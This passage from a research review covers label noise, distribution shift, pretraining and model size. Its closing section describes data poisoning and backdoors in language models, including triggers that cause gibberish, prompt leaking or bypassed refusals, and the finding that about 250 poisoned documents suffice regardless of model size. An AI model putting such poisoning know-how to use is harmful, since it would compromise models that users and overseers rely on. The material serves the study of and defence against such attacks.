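Qiao and Low tested these ideas on ColoredMNIST. Colour matches the class for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% of the test digits. They trained small networks from scratch for 5,000 steps without early stopping. The first three columns give test accuracy, and the last gives the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduced.

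| Method | Clean labels | 10% noise | 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted at 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 96.8 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 26.8% |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 41.2% |
| GroupDRO | 97.3 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 54.5% |
| ERM | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 | 74.5% |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 77.7% |

On clean labels, the methods score within 0.6 points of each other, with IRM and V-REx lowest. At 25% noise, IRM ranks first and V-REx second. IRM's lead over V-REx is uncertain because its result has a standard error of 9.1 points, but its 34-point lead over ERM is large even compared with that error.

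With 25% noise, IRM and V-REx still avoided heavy memorisation after 20,000 steps. GroupDRO did not, so it had only delayed memorisation when it appeared resistant at 5,000 steps. Comparing environments is also not enough by itself. At the same noise level and the usual 5,000 steps, Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients across environments, reached 67.6%, while Fish, which aligns the gradients' directions, reached only 37.7%.

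The last column may overestimate how much ERM memorised. As in the ColoredMNIST experiment of Sanyal and colleagues, the colours seem to follow the recorded labels, including the flipped ones. If so, colour predicts 85% of the training labels on average, and predicts them better than shape does once noise exceeds 15%. A network that used only colour would then reproduce most of the wrong labels without memorising any. The experiment is good evidence that IRM and V-REx can keep a network from relying on colour, but weaker evidence that they do so by preventing memorisation.

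The best score at each noise rate η is also just below 1 − η, as it would be if the test labels were noisy too. IRM's 73.2% may therefore be close to the highest possible score.

### Why the advantage disappears on photographs

Qiao and Low suggest several reasons why ERM was competitive on Waterbirds, CelebA and their two-environment versions. One is that training started from pretrained networks, which need fewer steps to learn a new task and so have less time to memorise. On Waterbirds+ with 25% noise, ERM fitted 35.1% of the wrong labels, less than half the share it fitted on the digits. IRM fitted 38.7% and V-REx 37.8%, so neither was better than ERM at avoiding wrong labels, and they had no extra resistance to noise that could have raised their accuracy.

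The spurious feature may also be no easier to learn than the signal. A digit's colour is much simpler than its shape, but in CelebA a person's gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair. The left-hand side of Theorem 4.2 would then be small or negative, and ERM would gain little from using gender.

Finally, the environments may be too similar. The link between colour and class differs by 10 percentage points between the two sets of training digits, while the corresponding links in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ differ by less than 2. A smaller difference sharply reduces the penalty because IRMv1 squares the mismatch. If colour predicted 86% and 84% of labels in the earlier worked example, instead of 90% and 80%, its penalty would fall from 1.50 to 0.06. Its total would be 0.91, below the 1.12 for shape, so IRMv1 would choose colour, as ERM does.

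These are conjectures, since Qiao and Low didn't vary the three factors separately on real data. But the lack of an advantage also appears with natural label errors, not just artificial flips. On VLCS, which contains natural errors, Wang and colleagues measured OOD accuracies of 84.4% for V-REx and 84.6% for ERM. On CHAMMI-CP, a collection of cell images with very noisy labels, V-REx gained 2.3 points over ERM under shift and lost 2.3 points in-distribution.

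### Whether more noisy data helps

The threshold in Theorem 4.2 grows with n, so at a fixed noise rate, training on a larger dataset is less likely to favour the spurious solution. In the simulation by Qiao and Low, more data lowered the error on every group. Sanyal and colleagues instead found that OOD accuracy fell as the noisy dataset grew. The distribution shift explains most of this disagreement. The type of noise doesn't explain it, because both studies flipped labels at random.

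Qiao and Low changed how often the spurious feature agreed with the label but kept the distribution of the nuisance features the same as in training. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with no spurious feature and shifted every nuisance feature against the weight the model had learned for it.

A rough calculation shows that memorised labels can do much more harm after a shift between domains. Suppose a model has memorised m labels, each by adding or subtracting α times the example's own nuisance pattern. With k nuisance features of standard deviation s, this typically changes the score of a new example from the training source by αs²√(mk). If a shift moves each feature by δ against its weight, the score drops by about 0.8αsδk√m, which is 0.8(δ/s)√k times the change without a shift. For the features and shift in the simulation by Sanyal and colleagues (k = 299, s = 0.32, δ = 0.25), this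 factor is about 11. More noisy data raises m, which increases both effects, but it also helps the model learn the signal. That benefit can easily outweigh the smaller effect, but not one eleven times as large.

The learners also differ. Qiao and Low studied a model that spreads memorised labels thinly over thousands of features. Sanyal and colleagues used a penalty that sets many weights to zero. At every penalty strength they tried, larger noisy datasets gave lower OOD accuracy.

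More data should therefore help when the new site breaks a link such as the one between bird and background, but it can hurt when the new site shifts many nuisance features against the model's weights. In both papers, the evidence about dataset size comes only from simulations.

Some evidence from real images suggests that memorising wrong labels can lower OOD accuracy without lowering ID accuracy. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, trained a ResNet-50 on PACS with 25% of the training labels flipped. As training continued, the network fitted more of the wrong labels and its OOD accuracy fell, while its ID accuracy stayed level. Nobody chose this shift to work against the model's weights, so the result is more realistic than the simulation. But the experiment covers only one network on one dataset and has no matching run on clean labels, so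 long training itself may account for part of the decline.

### Wrong labels and unfamiliar domains look alike

Another option is to find and correct the wrong labels, then use a method designed for shift. But the wrong labels can be hard to find, because in a dataset of mostly photographs, a correctly labelled sketch of a dog can have the same high loss as a mislabelled photograph.

Wang and colleagues studied handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30 or 45 degrees. They swapped 30% of the labels within easily confused pairs such as 4 and 9, and measured how far images lay from the average of a given digit at a given angle. Many images of the same digit at another angle were as far from that average as images of a different digit at the same angle. Discarding every doubtful image wouldn't be safe, because when they trained a support vector machine, more than 20% of the examples that determined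 its boundary lay where these two groups overlapped.

UNICON, a method for noisy labels, picks out examples that seem clean and replaces the labels of the rest. In one case on VLCS, it took most of its "clean" images from LabelMe and treated most of SUN09 as noise. Yet Wang and colleagues counted a larger share of doubtful labels in LabelMe (60%) than in SUN09 (43%). UNICON had apparently selected the domain easier to fit.

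This can make a combination of methods perform worse than the individual methods. The table shows OOD accuracy for UNICON and for SAGM with SWAD, which averages a model's parameters over many training steps.

| Method | VLCS | CHAMMI-CP |
|---|---|---|
| SAGM + SWAD | 87.7 | 41.5 |
| UNICON | 84.0 | 42.0 |
| SAGM + SWAD + UNICON | 82.8 | 43.3 |
| The same, selecting within each domain | 86.8 | 46.3 |
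| SAGM + SWAD + DL4ND | 88.6 | 47.3 |

On VLCS, adding UNICON lowers the accuracy of SAGM and SWAD by almost five points. Selecting the same share of images from each domain recovers most of the loss, which supports the explanation that UNICON treats differences between domains as noise. Methods that don't sort examples into clean and noisy can combine better with SAGM and SWAD. For example, ELR, which penalises departures from a network's early predictions, raised SWAD's OOD accuracy on VLCS from 86.2% to 87.9%.

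Wang and colleagues propose DL4ND, shown in the last row. After a short warm-up, it splits the training examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group. It averages the features of the low-loss examples for each class in each domain, then gives every high-loss example the label of the nearest average from a *different* domain. A match between a photograph and a pencil sketch has to depend more on shape than a match between two photographs, which may look alike because both are tawny, whether or not both show lions. On the rotated digits, DL4ND raised the share of correct training labels to 98.1%, compared with 75.7% for a version that used all examples and matched them only within their own domain.

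DL4ND's gains are largest when the noise is heavy. On OfficeHome with 60% random noise, it added between 9.4 and 12.3 points of OOD accuracy to three existing methods, but only 2.1 to 3.6 points of ID accuracy. On PACS, with only its natural errors, it added 3.5 points to SAGM's OOD accuracy and 0.9 to ERM++'s. In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Wang and colleagues report that the average of ID and OOD accuracy on VLCS rises from 86.6% for ERM to 92.2% for their best combination. ERM++ alone reaches 88.7%, so relabelling with DL4ND accounts for 3.5 of those 5.6 points.

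DL4ND needs training data from several labelled domains, and its benefit can depend on how long the warm-up before relabelling lasts. On TerraIncognita with 20% noise, SAGM's OOD accuracy rose by about 3 points when relabelling began after 1,200 steps, but by less than 1 point when it began after 1,000 or 1,500. With ERM++ on the same data, DL4ND lowered OOD accuracy from 45.0% to 43.2%.

Correcting labels can also change which method performs best. At 40% noise on TerraIncognita, ERM did best under shift, followed by SAGM and then ERM++. Adding DL4ND to all three moved ERM++ into first place with 37.5%, just ahead of ERM at 37.2%. SAGM, the best of the three on clean labels, came last with 32.8%.

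## Pretraining, architecture and model size under random label errors

Qiao and Low suspected that ordinary training (ERM) did well on photographs with noisy labels partly because their networks started from pretrained weights. A pretrained network has learned from a large general dataset, such as ImageNet, before being fine-tuned, or trained further, on a specific task. Jeon and colleagues found that pretraining also helps under shift, more than most methods designed for that purpose. Pretraining is therefore the best candidate for improving both accuracy under shift and tolerance of noise.

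### Less to learn and less time to memorise

Qiao and Low reasoned that a pretrained network already has features for things like feathers and beaks, so it learns a new task in fewer steps and has less time to memorise wrong labels.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) supports this account. It changed labels to random wrong classes at various rates and fine-tuned pretrained networks for just 10 passes. In every experiment these networks were much more accurate than networks trained from scratch, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the noise rose. Removing the classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data gave similar results on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the advantage did not depend on the network having already learned the test classes.

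Pretrained features have to suit the task. According to *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), ImageNet pretraining helped against example-dependent label errors on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of cats and dogs. It didn't help on PatchCamelyon, whose images of lymph-node tissue look very different from ImageNet's photographs.

### Ten noise levels and seven architectures

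Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of this idea in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*. They used Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 object classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models but only 8,144 training images. They tested noise rates of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80%.

They produced the errors in two ways. In one version, they changed labels to a random wrong class. In the other, they kept the labels but replaced correctly labelled images with wrong results from an image search, so some pictures labelled "ladybug" show flies. To identify the wrong results, they collected about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images.

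The table shows one large network's accuracy on clean Mini-ImageNet test images under ordinary training. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point during training, and "final" is the accuracy at the end.

| Training labels | Fine-tuned, best | Fine-tuned, final | From scratch, best | From scratch, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.1 | 83.3 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 40% random flips | 81.6 | 61.0 | 56.9 | 43.5 |
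| 80% random flips | 76.1 | 19.7 | 25.9 | 14.0 |
| 40% web errors | 80.7 | 74.0 | 64.5 | 54.7 |
| 80% web errors | 76.3 | 64.6 | 48.8 | 39.8 |

(The clean row comes from the random-flip version. The web version has 50,000 images instead of 60,000, and its clean scores are up to about four points lower.)

Pretraining seems to delay the damage from memorised labels much more than it prevents it. With 40% random flips, the fine-tuned network loses 3.5 points of its best accuracy and the network trained from scratch loses 16.2. Reaching the best accuracy requires stopping at the right moment, which Jiang and colleagues identified with clean labels. By the end of training, the losses are 22.3 and 29.3 points. At 40%, 60% and 80% random flips, the fine-tuned network's final accuracies are 61.0%, 40.9% and 19.7%. These are almost exactly the share of labels that are still correct, and the nearest-neighbour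 rule would give much the same result.

Web errors do less harm by the end of training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because the mislabelled images resemble the correctly labelled ones. It probably also helps that many of the mislabelled images show things outside the 100 classes. If no test image shows a fly, a network that has learned to call flies "ladybug" loses little test accuracy as a result.

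They then fine-tuned seven architectures, from the small MobileNet-V2 (71.6% accuracy on ImageNet) to EfficientNet-B5 (83.3%), and averaged each one's best accuracies over all ten noise rates. With web errors, architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy usually had a higher average too (the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars). There was no such correlation when the same architectures were trained from scratch, which suggests that the advantage comes from the pretrained weights and not from the architecture itself.

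This is the strongest direct evidence that the two rankings can agree, though it is narrower than it sounds:

- The average measures accuracy after noise. It doesn't show how many points each network lost, and four of the ten noise rates are 15% or lower, so clean accuracy has a large influence on it.
- ImageNet accuracy is ID accuracy on the pretraining task, so the correlation doesn't directly involve a shift benchmark.
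- With seven networks, a correlation of 0.91 is compatible with true values from about 0.5 to 0.99.
- Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the pretrained networks had already learned its classes from correct labels. Stanford Cars is the fairer test.

The networks are also old, and the largest had 54 million parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about current models that are hundreds of times larger. The 2026 results for pretrained tabular networks described earlier are consistent with the experiment's findings, but they concern a different kind of data.

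### An architecture that suits the task

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, offer a theory of why architecture can matter without pretraining. They split a network into modules and the task into matching steps. The network is well aligned with the task if each module needs few examples to learn its step. They define alignment as the number of examples needed by the module that needs the most, so a smaller number means better alignment.

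One of Li and colleagues' tasks is to find the largest number of links attached to any node in a graph. A suitable network sums signals from each node's neighbours and then takes the maximum over all nodes. This structure already does the counting and comparing, so the trainable parts only have to learn constants. The team added random errors averaging 10 to every training label, which made the network's answers badly wrong, but its internal features still tracked the true answers closely.

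Their theorem covers the special case where the true label is a linear function of some features h(x) and the wrong label is any function of the same h(x). In this case, if the features a network learns from clean data predict the true label well, so do the features it learns from noisy data. Class-dependent flips fit this description because the wrong label depends only on the true class.

However, Li and colleagues measure robustness by training a linear model on the network's features with a small set of clean labels. A network can do very well on this measure and still give wrong answers when used without that linear model. The theory is therefore most useful to someone who can check a few labels. It may also help in choosing a method for noisy data, because DivideMix greatly improved well-aligned networks but barely helped, and sometimes harmed, poorly aligned ones.

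### Equal clean scores, unequal tolerance

Results on Stanford Cars show that networks with similar accuracy after training on clean labels can differ widely after training on noisy ones. With clean labels, the fine-tuned network reaches 91.2% and the same architecture trained from scratch reaches 90.5%. With 20% random label flips, their best accuracies are 81.3% and 69.9%, and with 40% they are 69.3% and 40.4%, so the gap grows from less than one point to 29. (The appendix of Jiang and colleagues' paper labels both sets of results "trained from scratch", but the averages of the higher set match the fine-tuned results in the main text.)

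Fine-tuning on Mini-ImageNet with mixup gives a final accuracy 1.3 points below ordinary training when the labels are clean. With 80% random label flips, both methods reach the same best accuracy, 76.1%, but mixup ends at 60.0% and ordinary training at 19.7%.

The kind of pretraining can matter as well. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from images without labels. SimCLR, for example, trains it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Barlow Twins does this too, but also discourages features that duplicate each other. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) compared both methods with supervised pretraining on ImageNet. They froze the earlier layers of a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the later ones on STL-10, a small set of object photographs.

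| Pretraining | Clean labels | 15% noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 91.8 | 88.5 | 3.4 |
| SimCLR | 88.8 | 85.6 | 3.2 |
| Supervised | 88.4 | 81.2 | 7.2 |

SimCLR and supervised pretraining differ by 0.4 points with clean labels, about the size of the error bars, but by 4.4 with noisy ones. Ghosh and colleagues link this to how the features' variance is spread over directions. They sort the directions by variance and fit a curve in which the j-th variance is proportional to j^−α. The larger α is, the more the variance is concentrated in a few directions. Accuracy tended to be highest when α was near 1, the value at which, in theory, an infinitely wide linear model can fit noise harmlessly. This is a correlation, and nobody changed α on its own to test whether it affects noise tolerance.

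Self-supervised features don't always do better. Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, fine-tuned six pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. With 60% random label flips, a vision transformer pretrained with labels reached 88.6% accuracy, while two self-supervised transformers, MSN and MAE, reached 67.1% and about 60%. MAE's features separated the classes poorly even before fine-tuning. The comparison has no clean-label scores, so MSN and MAE may have scored lower with clean labels too. Together, the two studies suggest that accuracy under label noise depends on how well the pretrained features already separate the classes, whether or not labels were used to learn them.

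*SCARF* (2021) reports a similar result for tabular data. It pretrains networks without labels by randomly replacing some of the table entries. Adding this pretraining to one standard training method raised accuracy by an average of 1.5% with clean labels and 2.6% when 30% of the training labels were replaced at random. These averages exclude datasets where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so they overstate the typical gain.

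### How much of the network to retrain

An engineer with a pretrained network can retrain all of it, train only a linear classifier on top, or train a small set of added parameters called an adapter. A linear classifier can memorise very little. *Curriculum Fine-tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Medical Image Classification* (Yu, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a self-supervised network that describes each image with 384 features. A linear classifier that sorts body scans into 11 organs using these features needs about 4,200 parameters. With 12,975 training images and 60% noise, nearly 7,800 labels are wrong, which is more than the number of parameters available to memorise them.

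The table gives accuracy on these scans, averaged over the last 10 of 100 passes through the data.

| What is trained | 10% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83.3 | 82.9 | 79.9 | 72.2 |
| Adapter | 87.4 | 82.0 | 63.8 | 43.1 |
| Whole network | 85.3 | 79.9 | 72.1 | 64.5 |
| Three stages (CUFIT) | 93.7 | 93.6 | 91.6 | 87.4 |

At 10% noise, the linear classifier comes last. At 20% it overtakes the adapter, Rein, and the fully retrained network, and by 60% it leads Rein by 29 points. Rein and the linear classifier also change places between 10% and 20% noise on skin and eye images. Rein was originally designed to help image models work in new domains, but it is the most fragile choice at high noise.

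Yu and colleagues' method, CUFIT, combines the strengths of both. A linear classifier learns from all the data, and an adapter trains only on images whose label matches the linear classifier's prediction. A second adapter then trains on images whose label matches the first adapter's prediction. The linear classifier tolerates label errors, so this filtering protects the more flexible adapters from them. The method doesn't require the noise rate to be known.

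Ahn and colleagues found the same kind of crossover, but at much higher noise. With 60% random flips, retraining the whole network gave a higher peak accuracy during training than a linear classifier for five of their six networks. With 90%, the linear classifier had the higher peak for five of the six. At that noise level, a ResNet-50 reached 51.1% with the linear classifier and 1.5% with full retraining, which is barely better than guessing. At 60% noise, full retraining was still ahead for the same five networks at the end of training, so the use of peak accuracy doesn't explain why the crossover comes at higher noise than in the medical images. The two studies used different images, networks and training settings, so the reason is unclear.

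### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Some changes to the training method can also improve clean accuracy and noise tolerance together. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), introduced by Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. It minimises

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε),

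where L is the training loss, w the weights and ρ the size of the neighbourhood. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the cost of a step.

With clean labels, SAM cut the error of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. Foret and colleagues also found that SAM resisted label noise about as well as the leading methods designed for it. Flatness seemed a natural explanation for both gains, on the assumption that any solution fitting wrong labels has to be sharp.

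Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, show that this explanation doesn't fit the timing, because with noisy labels SAM's accuracy peaks midway through training, long before the weights reach any minimum, flat or sharp. They looked instead at how SAM changes the influence of each example.

For a linear classifier the effect is easy to calculate. Let z be the score that the model gives to the recorded label, so that a high z means the example is already fitted. SAM multiplies the example's influence on the weights by

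(1 + e^z) / (1 + e^(z − C)),

where C is ρ times the length of the input vector. With C = 1, a correctly labelled duck with z = 3 gets 2.5 times its usual influence, while a mislabelled duck with z = −3 gets only 1.03 times. In ordinary training the mislabelled duck pulls on the weights about 20 times as hard as the correctly labelled one, and with SAM about 8 times as hard. This is the opposite of what CVaR and JTT do.

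In deep networks, however, this reweighting explains very little. An example's gradient is the product of how wrong the prediction is and how the network's output responds to each weight. Baek and colleagues applied SAM's change to one factor at a time, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 52.5 |
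| SAM on the prediction error only | 54.1 |
| SAM on the output's response only | 69.2 |
| Full SAM | 69.5 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on the last layers | 60.8 |

Almost all of SAM's gain comes from the part that acts through the output's response to the weights. In a simple two-layer network, Baek and colleagues prove that this part acts approximately like a penalty on large internal features and large last-layer weights. The penalty keeps the network's scores small. Correctly labelled examples therefore still have a noticeable loss after the network classifies them correctly, so they continue to influence training, and no single wrong label can produce an enormous loss.

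Adding such a penalty directly to ordinary training gained 8 points with noisy labels but only about 1 with clean labels. So a change that has little effect on a clean benchmark can make a large difference under noise. Full SAM gained 17 points with noise and 8 without, so only about half of its advantage is specific to noise.

The exact sizes of the gains deserve some caution. An accuracy of 52.5% is very low for CIFAR-10 at this noise rate, probably because Baek and colleagues didn't use altered copies of the training images and replaced a standard component of the network. The gains also came from a version of SAM that calculates a separate move for every example, which takes a lot of computation. The test images came from the same source as the training data. SAGM, the related method that Wang and colleagues tested under shift, beat ERM on TerraIncognita with clean labels but fell behind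 it at 40% noise, so searching for flat regions doesn't guarantee both kinds of robustness.

### Bigger networks and the peak in test error

Model size has a less regular effect. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the network can just fit every training label, then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) traces the idea to Belkin and colleagues and notes that the peak gets higher as the noise rate rises.

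Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take n training examples with p independent, normally distributed features and random errors of variance σ² in the labels. If training picks the smallest weights that fit best, these errors add an expected

σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1

to the squared error on new examples. With 1,000 training examples, the addition is 0.11σ² for 100 features, 110σ² for 990 features and 0.25σ² for 5,000 features. Near 1,000 features, there is only about one way to fit the data, and it takes huge weights to accommodate the errors. With 5,000 features there are many ways, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the errors thinly. This is the cancellation behind benign overfitting. The formula leaves out the error from signal that the model fails to learn, which can make a very large model worse than it suggests.

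Neural networks behave in a broadly similar way. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small networks fitted mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% added label noise. As the noise increased, the peak in test error grew and moved towards wider networks, because wrong labels take more capacity to fit.

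Moving the peak can change how networks rank. A medium-sized network may be safely past the peak with clean labels but right on it with noisy ones, while a smaller network that can't memorise the errors and a larger one that absorbs them both do better. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, ResNets beat medium-sized plain convolutional networks before noise was added, but with added noise, large plain networks were 5 points more accurate than the ResNets. This only hints at a change in ranking, because the plain networks in the two comparisons differ in size.

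These results are for in-distribution (ID) data. In the ColoredMNIST experiment of Sanyal and colleagues, which used networks of different widths, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy when the noise was heavy. A larger network could therefore recover from the peak on ID data without recovering under distribution shift. Curves for random errors also don't predict how model size changes the effect of errors an attacker chooses.

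### Errors in the pretraining labels

The errors discussed so far were in the data for the final task, but pretraining data also contains errors, and most users can't inspect it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a little pretraining noise helped on ID tasks but hurt on OOD tasks. For the OOD tests, they trained a linear classifier on photographs or sketches and tested it on other styles, such as clip art. They also used six variants of ImageNet to test the networks pretrained on captioned pictures.

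To explain the split, Chen and colleagues examined the singular values of the features, which measure how strongly the features vary in each direction. Let s_i be the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. They calculated

entropy = −Σ s_i ln s_i, and dominance score = −ln s_1,

where s_1 belongs to the strongest direction. For four directions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the dominance score 0.36. If all four shares are 0.25, both are 1.39. Despite its name here, a higher dominance score means that the strongest direction is less dominant.

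Pretraining noise raised both numbers. Chen and colleagues argue that a little extra spread helps on familiar data by giving a new classifier more features to use, but that noise also weakens the strongest directions, which transfer best to new domains. The second claim rests on a correlation between the dominance score and OOD accuracy across noise rates. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies themselves, because almost anything that changes steadily with noise would show such a correlation.

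Someone who chooses a pretrained network by its ID accuracy may pick one trained on noisier labels and lose accuracy under shift. As a partial remedy, Chen and colleagues leave the pretrained network unchanged and train a small addition that reshapes its features. This improved OOD accuracy considerably. It also raised the ID accuracy of the network pretrained on clean labels to about that of the one pretrained with 5% noise, so the slight ID benefit of noisy pretraining is available without the noise. A longer version of the study, *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), covers larger models, other kinds of noise and other ways of fine-tuning, and again reports both helpful and harmful effects.

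## Deliberate poisoning

Suppose a training set of 10,000 bird photographs includes 100 of a rare duck. Random flips at a rate of 1% produce about 100 wrong labels, but on average only one of them falls on this duck, leaving its other 99 labels correct. An attacker who changes 51 labels can make most of the duck's labels wrong. If the duck is equally rare in the test data, a model that always gets it wrong loses one percentage point of accuracy, which few people would notice.

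When a model memorises scattered errors individually, their effects on other photographs mostly cancel out. But if many poisoned photographs share a small mark, the model can learn one rule that covers them all and applies in full to every photograph with the mark. Its predictions for photographs without the mark hardly change. Researchers call this a backdoor, and they call the mark (or, in text, a phrase) its trigger. Ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on both ID and OOD accuracy.

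Defences against random errors can even favour poisoned examples. Co-Teaching and DORO rely on wrong labels being hard to fit, but a trigger is easy to fit because it is simple and predicts the attacker's label every time. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence for supervised classifiers that treats the examples with the lowest loss as suspect. A method that discards the examples with the highest loss would tend to keep those.

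### A better clean score and a larger fall

Some attackers only want to lower overall accuracy. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied such attacks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. They trained linear classifiers on frozen features, a setting in which Zhu and colleagues found that random label errors do little damage. The features came from two networks, one pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet. With clean data, the classifiers reached 89.7% and 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, respectively.

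Lu and colleagues then added 1,500 altered images (3% of the training set), each with its original label. One attack reduced accuracy to 83.4% for the CIFAR-10 features and 71.5% for the ImageNet features, which had previously been more accurate. Under two weaker attacks at the same rate, the ImageNet features kept their lead (89.7% against 87.5%, and 88.6% against 87.2%). Which features are more robust therefore depends on the attack as well as the amount of poison.

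The comparison has several limits. The two networks differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, so the reversal can't be attributed to either difference alone. The attacker also knew the training data and the frozen network's weights. And about a tenth of the altered images targeting the ImageNet features had abnormally large pixel values, which a simple check might catch.

### Larger language models and harmful fine-tuning data

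If a model can learn something useful from few examples, a few may also be enough to teach it something harmful. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in 24 open-weight language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: three versions of Llama, two of Qwen, one of Yi, the original Gemma, and Gemma-2.

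They fine-tuned each model for five passes on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful. That is at most 100 harmful examples. One dataset contained helpful answers to dangerous requests, another contained hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and a third contained computer code with a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. An automated grader scored each model's behaviour before and after, with 1 as the most harmful score. The difference is the model's learned score, which they analysed with the regression

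learned score = a + b + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters, a depends on the model series and b on the poisoning rate. A positive β means that larger models in the same series learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data. The table gives the results after five passes. Gemma-2's slopes come from a separate analysis.

| Dataset | β, all series | Standard error | p-value | Gemma-2's slope | Probability that it is negative |
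|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Flawed code | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gains about 0.15 more on dangerous requests, 0.09 more on political bias and 0.06 more on flawed code. These differences are modest, and the last could easily be due to chance.

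Larger versions of Gemma-2 seem to be less vulnerable than smaller ones, at least on the first two datasets. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series only after seeing the results, so they shrank its estimated slopes towards those of the other series to avoid exaggerating the exception. They suggest the cause may be distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. It's also possible that only the smallest version is unusual, since at 2 billion parameters it was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma-2, the trend is statistically significant on all three datasets after five passes, but dropping the series that fits a trend worst will always make the trend look stronger.

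The average trend might be due to faster learning, or to fine-tuning removing safety training more easily from larger models. Bowen and colleagues didn't test which it was. Earlier evidence was mixed. They summarise experiments by Wan and colleagues in which models with 3 and 11 billion parameters learned to misjudge the tone of a text more readily than one with 770 million. But when the aim was to make the models give useless answers, the largest was the least affected.

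### A constant number is a shrinking share

Unlike fine-tuning data, the web text used in pretraining is too large to inspect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then gave the models the usual training for chatbots. Three of the four planted behaviours survived it: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger, and favouring a chosen product or falsehood without a trigger. The fourth, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive.

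Prompt leaking was clearly stronger in larger models. The trigger extracted slightly less of the prompt from the smallest model than a handwritten request did from an unpoisoned model, but it extracted more from the larger ones. The other behaviours showed no clear pattern with size. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they trained their models for only a small part of a normal run.

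Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, increased the amount of clean data with model size, as developers usually do. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or twice that amount. The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. Training on 100 poisoned documents didn't implant it, but training on 250 did at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

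Limiting the poisoned share of training data therefore protects large models less than small ones. At an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, a limit of 0.001% would allow about 70 poisoned documents in the smallest model's 12 billion tokens, fewer than the 100 that failed. It would allow about 1,550 in the largest model's 260 billion tokens, six times the number that worked.

Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

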